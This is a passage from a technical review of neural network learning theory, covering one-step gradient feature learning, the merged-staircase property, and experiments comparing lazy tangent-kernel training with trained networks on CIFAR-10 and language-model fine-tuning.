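The theorem uses exact gradients over the whole distribution, so it gives no sample size. Its error bound includes terms of order k⁸/√m and mk/√d. Both are small only if m is well above k¹⁶ and d is well above k³⁴. For k = 7, k³⁴ is about 5 × 10²⁸. The separation still exceeds every polynomial in d, because k can grow like a small power of d.

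### One large gradient step

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, showed that a single step can also find the relevant directions when the inputs are standard normal and carry no hint about the target. Their target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on x only through r directions,

f*(x) = g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x),

with r much smaller than d. Let H be the average matrix of second derivatives of f*. The function does not change in directions perpendicular to u₁, …, u_r, so Hw lies in their span for every vector w. The theorem assumes that H has rank r, which means that these vectors fill the span.

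With paired initialisation the network starts at zero, and under the squared loss the first gradient for neuron j is −2aⱼ E[f*(x) x 1[wⱼ·x ≥ 0]]. For f*(x) = x₁² − 1 and a hidden weight vector w of length 1, this expectation is exactly

(2w₁e₁ − w₁²w)/√(2π),

where e₁ is the unit vector along the first coordinate. In 100 dimensions w₁ is typically about 0.1, so the first term is about 20 times as long as the second and the gradient points almost exactly along the relevant direction. In general, once the target's constant and linear parts are gone, the expectation is Hw/√(2π) plus terms of order 1/d, and the leading term has length of order 1/√d.

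The leading term also determines how much data the step needs. Each example contributes a vector of length about √d to the gradient, so averaging n of them leaves noise of length about √(d/n). The noise is smaller than 1/√d only when n is well above d².

Weight decay again erases the initial weights, leaving each neuron with a multiple of its gradient. The neurons now respond to x almost entirely through the r relevant directions. Fitting the output weights is a random-features problem in r dimensions instead of d, which takes about rᵖ neurons. The whole procedure needs on the order of

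d²r + drᵖ

examples, apart from logarithms and a factor for how evenly H covers the relevant directions.

For d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, the two terms are 20,000 and 1,600, for a total of 21,600, compared with dᵖ = 100 million for a kernel. Using 100 million overstates the gap, because the degree-4 part of a polynomial in 100 variables has only about 4.4 million coefficients, but the kernel still needs about 200 times as many examples. The omitted factor depends on κ, the inverse of H's smallest nonzero eigenvalue (in absolute value), divided by √r. With this factor included, the terms become d²rκ² and drᵖκ²ᵖ, and raising κ from 1 to 2 increases the total from 21,600 to about 490,000.

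The algorithm differs from ordinary training in several ways:

- It subtracts the best constant and linear fit from the labels. A linear part would add the same vector to every neuron's gradient, with a length that does not shrink as d grows, and would drown out Hw.
- It trains the hidden weights for exactly one step, with a step size of order √d.
- It then draws new random biases. The biases start at zero, and with r = 1 every neuron would otherwise be a multiple of max(0, z) or max(0, −z), where z = u₁·x.
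- From then on it trains only the output weights.

Using fresh examples for the last stage is optional, but it removes the factor d from the second term, which lowers the total in the example to 20,016. Damian and colleagues believe that a more careful analysis would remove this factor without fresh data. They left joint training of both layers as an open problem because the dependence between the layers is hard to control.

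In one experiment, the target function varied along a single direction in ten dimensions and was the sum of a degree-2 part and a degree-4 part, each contributing half of the mean square. The algorithm's excess error fell to nearly zero with 100 neurons, while random features and the tangent kernel fitted only the degree-2 part, even with 1,000 neurons. Once the network has learned the directions, it can also learn a new polynomial in the same directions by retraining only the output layer. This takes about rᵖ new examples, a number that does not depend on d.

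If the target has only a degree-p part, with p at least 3, then H is zero, so the rank condition fails and the leading term disappears. Damian and colleagues prove that, for such targets, methods based on noisy averages of the label times a function of the input, such as squared-loss gradients, must estimate these averages to an accuracy of about d^(−p/4). This suggests that they need d^(p/2) examples, although the step from accuracy to sample size is heuristic.

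### Learning in stages

Gradient descent learns the relevant coordinates of some targets one after another. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) considers inputs made of d random signs and targets that depend on a fixed number of them, z₁, z₂ and so on. It describes which of these targets a two-layer network can learn with a number of examples proportional to d. The network's output has a factor of 1/m, so the neurons have to move substantially, and each step of stochastic gradient descent uses fresh examples.

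A target has the merged-staircase property if one can order its monomials so that each contains at most one variable that has not appeared before. The function z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ has the property, while z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ do not. All three have degree 3, and any linear method on fixed features needs on the order of d³ examples to learn each one.

The reason lies in how the hidden weights start to grow. Let uᵢ be a neuron's weight on zᵢ. In high dimensions uᵢ starts close to zero, and while the network's output is small it grows at a rate proportional to

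E[f*(z) zᵢ σ′(u·z)].

At u = 0, the growth rate of uᵢ is nonzero only if the target contains zᵢ as a monomial by itself. For z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, only u₁ grows at first. Once u₁ is nonzero, σ′(u₁z₁) varies with z₁, and the second monomial contributes E[z₁σ′(u₁z₁)] to the growth of u₂. The third monomial then makes u₃ grow in the same way. For z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, the growth rate of u₂ has the average of z₃ as a factor, which is zero, so u₂ and u₃ stay at zero. In a simulation with 100 neurons and 100 dimensions, stochastic gradient descent learned the four monomials of a longer staircase in order of degree.

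Abbe and colleagues prove that the property is necessary, and sufficient for almost every choice of coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. Swapping z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄ leaves the function z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ unchanged, so every neuron keeps u₁ = u₂ and u₃ = u₄. The network must then give z₁z₃, z₂z₄, z₁z₄ and z₂z₃ the same coefficient, although the target contains only the first two. The best common coefficient is ½, which leaves an error of a quarter of the target's mean square. The sufficiency proof trains the hidden layer first and the output layer second, and for general staircases it uses a polynomial activation of very high degree.

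The necessity result applies only when the number of examples is proportional to d. The product of two coordinates violates the staircase property, but with normal inputs its matrix H has rank 2, so Damian and colleagues' algorithm learns it from about d² examples. Their proof relies on the small random weights that the staircase analysis treats as zero.

### When success requires a useful initial kernel

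In these examples, the first gradient already contains information about the target. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* that this must be true under certain conditions, which gives a partial converse to the separations. They measure a predictor by its edge, which is how far its loss is below that of always predicting zero. With labels ±1 and the squared loss, predicting zero has a loss of ½.

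Suppose that the network's initial output is zero on every input, and that its outputs and gradients never exceed a size C. Suppose also that gradient descent beats the zero predictor even if each gradient contains an arbitrary error of length up to τ. Then, for the squared loss, some linear predictor on the initial gradient features has an edge of at least

τ²/(2C²).

The initial gradient must have length at least τ, because otherwise zero would be an acceptable estimate of it and gradient descent might never move. The linear approximation at initialisation has the same gradient there, so a small step against the gradient lowers its loss too. A step of length s lowers it by at least sτ − s²C²/2, and choosing s = τ/C² gives the bound.

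Gradients estimated from n examples have an error of about C/√n, so the guaranteed edge is only about 1/(2n), or 0.00005 for 10,000 examples. Malach and colleagues also show that the true edge can be very small. In their example the label is again a parity, most inputs are uniform, and a small share α have coordinates biased towards +1. A specially built network learns any such parity exactly in one step. But for every kernel of polynomial size, there is some parity on which its edge is not much above α/2. In their experiments, an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 neurons also learned such a parity on 7 of 128 coordinates.

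The zero start is essential, as a second example shows. Most inputs are drawn uniformly and labeled with the correct parity, but a fraction α are copies of one fixed input, labeled at random. That input is +1 on the relevant coordinates and −1 elsewhere. No coordinate correlates with the label, so the gradient features have no edge. But if the network starts by predicting −1 everywhere, the first step raises its outputs, and the change in each weight depends on the average of its coordinate. That average is α for relevant coordinates and −α for the others, so one step identifies the parity.

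For the squared loss, a weaker converse holds for any initialization. It guarantees that some tangent kernel has an edge, but that kernel is computed at weights found by running gradient descent with all labels set to zero, so it depends on the input distribution.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Statisticians call targets that depend on only a few directions of the input multi-index models. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) contrasts algorithms designed for this structure with gradient descent on a network, which must learn the structure from data. Recent work has lowered the number of examples that networks need and has begun to cover less artificial training procedures.

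*The Generative Leap* (2025) explains why d² examples are often more than necessary. It classifies targets by the lowest degree at which the label, or any function of it, correlates with the directions still to be found. For example, the label z⁴ − 6z² + 3, with z = u·x, is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree below 4, but its square correlates with z², which lowers the relevant degree from 4 to 2. Efficient algorithms need about d^(k/2) examples when the degree k is at least 2, so here the number falls from about d² to about d.

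Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that a two-layer network can learn polynomials of constant degree in a constant number of directions with about d examples and d² computing time, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. This is close to the information-theoretic limit. The loss function can supply the label transformation. For example, the Huber loss caps the influence of large errors, so the first gradient depends on a capped version of the label.

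The saving over Damian and colleagues comes from taking many steps on the hidden layer. Near initialisation, each step roughly multiplies a neuron's weights by the same matrix, which amplifies the relevant directions more than the noise. Suppose d is 10,000, so a weight vector of length 1 starts with a component of about 0.01 in each relevant direction. Suppose also that each step multiplies a weaker relevant direction by 0.9 and the noise by 0.5, relative to the strongest direction. After one step the noise is 0.5 and still dominates. After 15 steps it is 0.00003, while the strongest component is 0.01 and the weaker one is 0.002. After 100 steps the weaker component has almost vanished too, so training has to stop after the noise fades but before the weaker component does.

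The theorem excludes targets whose directions emerge only in stages, and it still assumes that the hidden layer is trained before the output layer. Zhang and colleagues describe a concurrent analysis of standard gradient descent with n proportional to d. This analysis finds the sample size at which the network begins to detect the first hard direction, but does not prove that the network then learns the target.

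*Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) studies training without subtracting the linear part of the target. The first gradient step changes all neurons along nearly the same direction, so it learns only one direction, and only from the parts of the target that have a linear component. The second step doesn't have this restriction and can learn further directions.

Two papers cover joint training of both layers, but only for a linear target. *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) proves that gradient descent on finitely many examples converges for a network with two ReLU neurons. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues extend this to any width of at least two in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026). They use plain stochastic gradient descent on a fixed training set, with one example per step, a constant step size and no regularisation.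 The inputs are standard normal, and the initial weights must be very small.

For a target βθ·x, where θ has length 1, every neuron ends up pointing almost exactly along θ or −θ. With four or more neurons, infinitely many other arrangements also fit the target exactly, and gradient descent would stay at any of them if it started there. From a small start it avoids them because of the identity

E[(θ·x) x 1[w·x ≥ 0]] = θ/2,

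which holds for every nonzero w, since x and −x are equally likely. While the output is still small, the target therefore pulls each neuron along θ or −θ with a force that does not depend on where the neuron points. The hard part of the proof is to show that the neurons stay aligned as they grow.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires d/ε² examples and d²/ε³ steps for a relative error of ε. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is a million examples and 10 billion steps. Linear regression recovers the same target exactly from 100 examples. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that ordinary training can reorganise the hidden layer, but training has no advantage over fixed features on the target they study.

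## What trained networks do

Practical networks are far narrower than the theorems require, but they may still train lazily, with their features nearly fixed, because the theorems' widths are sufficient but not necessary. Even a very wide network can change its features if its output scale or step size differs from the one in the theorems.

### Laziness without width

Chizat and colleagues argue that lazy training comes from the scale of a model's output, not from the number of neurons. For example, the model h(w) = w² − 1 has one weight. If it starts at w = 1, where its output is 0, and the target is 1, training moves w to about 1.41, and the slope 2w rises from 2 to 2.83. If we multiply the output by 100, w only has to reach about 1.005, and the slope changes by 0.5%. The scaled model stays almost exactly linear in w throughout training, even though it has only one weight.

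In general, multiplying the output by α means that the weights have to move only about 1/α as far, so the model's derivatives change less. For the squared loss, training is lazy if

‖h(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²h(w₀)‖ / ‖Dh(w₀)‖²

is far below 1, where Dh and D²h are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights. This quantity is ½ in the example and 0.005 after the scaling. The initial output must stay small, because α multiplies it too, and paired initialisation ensures this.

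Large initial weights also make training lazy. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. Daniely's 2019 theorem similarly relies on very large output weights. But laziness alone does not guarantee a good fit. Chizat and colleagues prove that when a model has too few weights to fit the data, lazy training converges to a local minimum that is generally not global.

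### How far one neuron moves

In the first section's example, the two-layer network's output was scaled by 1/√m, and each of the roughly m/2 active neurons had to shift by 2/√m to raise it by 1. If the factor is 1/m instead, a shift of s raises the output by (m/2)·s/m = s/2, so each active neuron must shift by 2 at every width.

| Width | Shift with 1/√m | Shift with 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 |
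| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 2 |

About 95% of neurons start within 2 of switching on or off for a given input. Many would switch off partway through a shift of 2, so the rest would have to move further to compensate. The required shift is therefore only roughly 2, but it does not shrink as the network gets wider.

Chizat and colleagues bound the quantity above by order 1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)) for a general factor α(m). Any factor that shrinks more slowly than 1/m therefore leads to lazy training in a wide enough network. With a factor of 1/m, the second term stays at 1. The output is then an average over neurons, and as the width grows, the neurons approach a continuous distribution that changes during training according to a partial differential equation. This is the mean-field limit. Reaching this limit requires a step size about m times as large as with 1/√m, because each neuron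 has a smaller gradient and must move further. Chizat and Bach proved in 2018 that training in this limit reaches a global minimum if the initial neurons are diverse enough. Like Jacot and colleagues' theorem, this result is for infinite width.

### Experiments with the output scale

Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks to imitate a fixed network with three hidden neurons. In a two-dimensional example with 15 training points and 20 hidden neurons, neurons with small initial weights turned towards the directions of the fixed network's three neurons. With large initial weights, the neurons hardly moved. Both networks reached nearly zero training loss.

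In an experiment with 50 neurons and 1,000 training points in 100 dimensions, the test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at that of the linearised model. Another experiment varied the width. With the scaling factor 1/√m, which makes training lazy, wider networks generalised poorly, while with 1/m the test loss stayed close to zero.

They then turned to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The width of such a network is its number of filters, or channels, per layer. On CIFAR-10, they multiplied the output of VGG-11, a common convolutional network, by factors from 1 to 10 million, after subtracting its initial output. Test accuracy dropped substantially as the factor grew and then levelled off. To give lazy training a better chance, they widened VGG-11 eightfold and ResNet-18, a residual network, sevenfold:

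| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, ordinary | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-18, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

For comparison, an earlier method based on random features had reached 84.2%.

The lazy networks did not fit their training data, although they had more than enough weights to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to the tangent kernel of VGG-11. Its largest 0.2% of eigenvalues were about ten times as large as the rest, so gradient descent is slow along the other eigenvectors. Part of the gap in test accuracy may therefore come from unfinished training rather than poor features. Solving for the kernel predictor exactly avoids this problem.

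### Exact kernels against trained networks

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first efficient algorithm for computing the exact tangent kernel of convolutional networks. They compared these kernels on CIFAR-10 with trained networks of the same architecture and 1,024 channels per layer, using the squared loss and no data augmentation, batch normalisation or weight decay. Some of the networks used pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the final layer. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

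| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best network was about 6 percentage points more accurate than the best kernel. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits and that theories of the lazy regime probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks. But the kernels were more accurate than the networks at three layers with pooling and at three to six layers without it. The three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training data, which may partly explain why it was less accurate. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but did not improve the kernel's.

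A year later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, separated several possible causes of such gaps. Their baseline networks had either three fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons or eight convolutional layers of 512 channels, and they trained with a small step size and no regularisation. Lee and colleagues also averaged the predictions of 64 networks with different initial weights, and tested the multi-layer version of the conjugate kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer. The accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent, were:

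| | One network | 64 networks averaged | Tangent kernel | Conjugate kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 47.8 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.6 |
| Convolutional | 56.7 | 67.3 | 66.6 | 66.7 |
| Convolutional with pooling | 80.3 | 84.1 | 77.0 | 78.0 |

Averaging several networks removes much of the noise from their random initialization. For fully connected networks, averaging closed the gap with the kernel completely, so a single network did worse mainly because of this noise. With pooling, even a single network beat both kernels.

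The conjugate kernel was usually at least as accurate as the tangent kernel, so the gradient features brought no benefit in these tests.

Two common training practices, large step sizes and weight decay, also broke the match between networks and kernels, even in wide networks. A wide network follows its linear approximation only if the step size stays below a critical value. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas in a lazy network they stay near their initial values. Convolutional networks without pooling, with explicit width factors like those in the theorems, reached 61.3% accuracy with weight decay. Adding early stopping raised this to 75.9%, above the tangent kernel's 66.8%.

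Similar accuracy does not show that a network is lazy, because a fixed kernel can improve for unrelated reasons. When Lee and colleagues preprocessed the images to even out their variance across directions, the accuracy of the tangent kernel with pooling rose from 77.0% to 83.2%, compared with 84.9% for a network on the same inputs. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reports 89% accuracy for a conjugate kernel with a local form of pooling and mirrored copies of the training images. This matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network.

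The computation required limited all these comparisons. Lee and colleagues needed about 1,200 GPU-hours to compute a single kernel with pooling for all of CIFAR-10. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023) points out that researchers had measured how networks improve as the amount of data grows by many orders of magnitude, but had not done the same for the corresponding kernels.

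### Small data sets

Kernels do best when data are scarce. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, trained a 14-layer convolutional tangent kernel and ResNet-34, a deeper residual network, on small random subsets of CIFAR-10:

| Training images | ResNet-34 | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| 320 | 33.2% | 36.6% |
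| 640 | 41.7% | 42.6% |
| 1,280 | 49.1% | 48.9% |

The kernel led ResNet-34 by up to 3.4 points and lost its lead at 1,280 images. With ten images, the difference was well within the variation between random subsets. ResNet-34 is not the finite version of this kernel, so the comparison shows which method is more useful but doesn't test whether ResNet-34 trains lazily.

Arora and colleagues' second experiment compared fully connected networks with the matching kernels on 90 small classification tasks. The kernels averaged 82.0% accuracy and the networks about 81%. The two were within 5 points on every task, while other classifiers sometimes differed from them by up to 20. They concluded that the kernel describes such networks well when data are scarce, and that networks start to behave this way at smaller widths than theory suggests.

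Jacot and colleagues had seen the same on a much smaller problem, training networks of widths 50 and 1,000 on four points of a circle, with ten random starts for each width. Even at width 50, the mean and spread of the trained outputs were close to the infinite-width prediction. These results and Du and colleagues' experiment on random labels show that lazy behaviour on simple tasks requires much smaller widths than those in the theorems.

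### Measuring the kernel during training

A more direct test is to track the tangent kernel during training. In *From Sublinear to Linear*, Aich, Aich and Wade (2025) trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s, using 11,982 images, a smooth activation and 250 steps of full gradient descent. During training, they measured the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel's Gram matrix on 100 of the images and the total distance the weights had moved.

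| Width | Step size | Fall in least eigenvalue | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 3% | 0.15 |
| 512 | 0.001 | 22% | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 0.001 | 83% | 1.87 |
| 1,024 | 0.0005 | 26% | 0.16 |

At a fixed step size, the widest network had the least stable kernel, which seems to contradict the theorems. This is probably because these networks use the standard weight scaling instead of an explicit factor of 1/√m. The kernel's initial least eigenvalue roughly doubled each time the width doubled, so the same step size has a larger effect in a wider network. Halving the step size at width 1,024 gave about the same result as at width 512. At width 512, almost all of the drop in the least eigenvalue occurred in the first 15 steps, after which it stayed nearly constant.

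Widths of a few hundred can therefore keep the kernel fairly stable with about 12,000 training examples, though these widths are far smaller than those for which the theorems guarantee stability. But Aich and colleagues used one random seed for these runs, and the smallest eigenvalue can stay stable while other parts of the kernel change. They also trained a small residual network on five classes of CIFAR-10. Its weights moved by about 2.1, but tracking the kernel required too much computation, and they did not claim that this network was lazy.

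St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, argue that the division into lazy training and feature learning is too simple. In their experiments on very wide ReLU networks, the change in each neuron's output vanished as the width grew, but the combined change across the last hidden layer did not. This combination is compatible with a fixed kernel. If each of m neurons changes its output by about 2/√m, the combined change has length about 2 at any width, but the vector of all m outputs has length of order √m, so the relative change still vanishes as m grows.

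St-Arnaud and colleagues cite findings by Hanin and Nica and by Seleznova and Kutyniok that the tangent kernel is highly random at initialisation when depth is large relative to width. A deep network must therefore be wider than a shallow one for a single infinite-width kernel to describe it.

In larger networks, the kernel changes in a way that depends on the labels. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel at the Edge of Stability* describes experiments on BERT-small, a small language model that had already learned from other data and was fine-tuned, or trained further, to classify 1,024 film reviews. The kernel's alignment with the labels rose during training, and larger steps again shifted this alignment towards the leading eigenvectors, although all runs stopped at about the same training loss. VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 showed the same shift when the number of steps was adjusted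 for the step size.

The largest model in these measurements is LLaMA 3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) compares the model's tangent kernel with the original during four passes over a set of science questions. Nearly all of the change came in the first pass. Over the next three, the similarity score changed by 0.0015 on average. The paper therefore uses the fixed kernel to predict the results of fine-tuning, not as an exact description of it.

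Trained networks vary in how close they stay to the lazy regime. Small fully connected networks with small step sizes can be nearly lazy at ordinary widths. The more accurate convolutional networks were not, and larger steps or weight decay move networks further from the lazy regime. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise describes practical networks as often far from the kernel limit, and attributes the difference to the combination of initial scale, step size and width. The language-model measurements above cover only fine-tuning, which starts from features shaped by earlier training, so they do not show how much the kernel changes when a language model learns from random initial weights.
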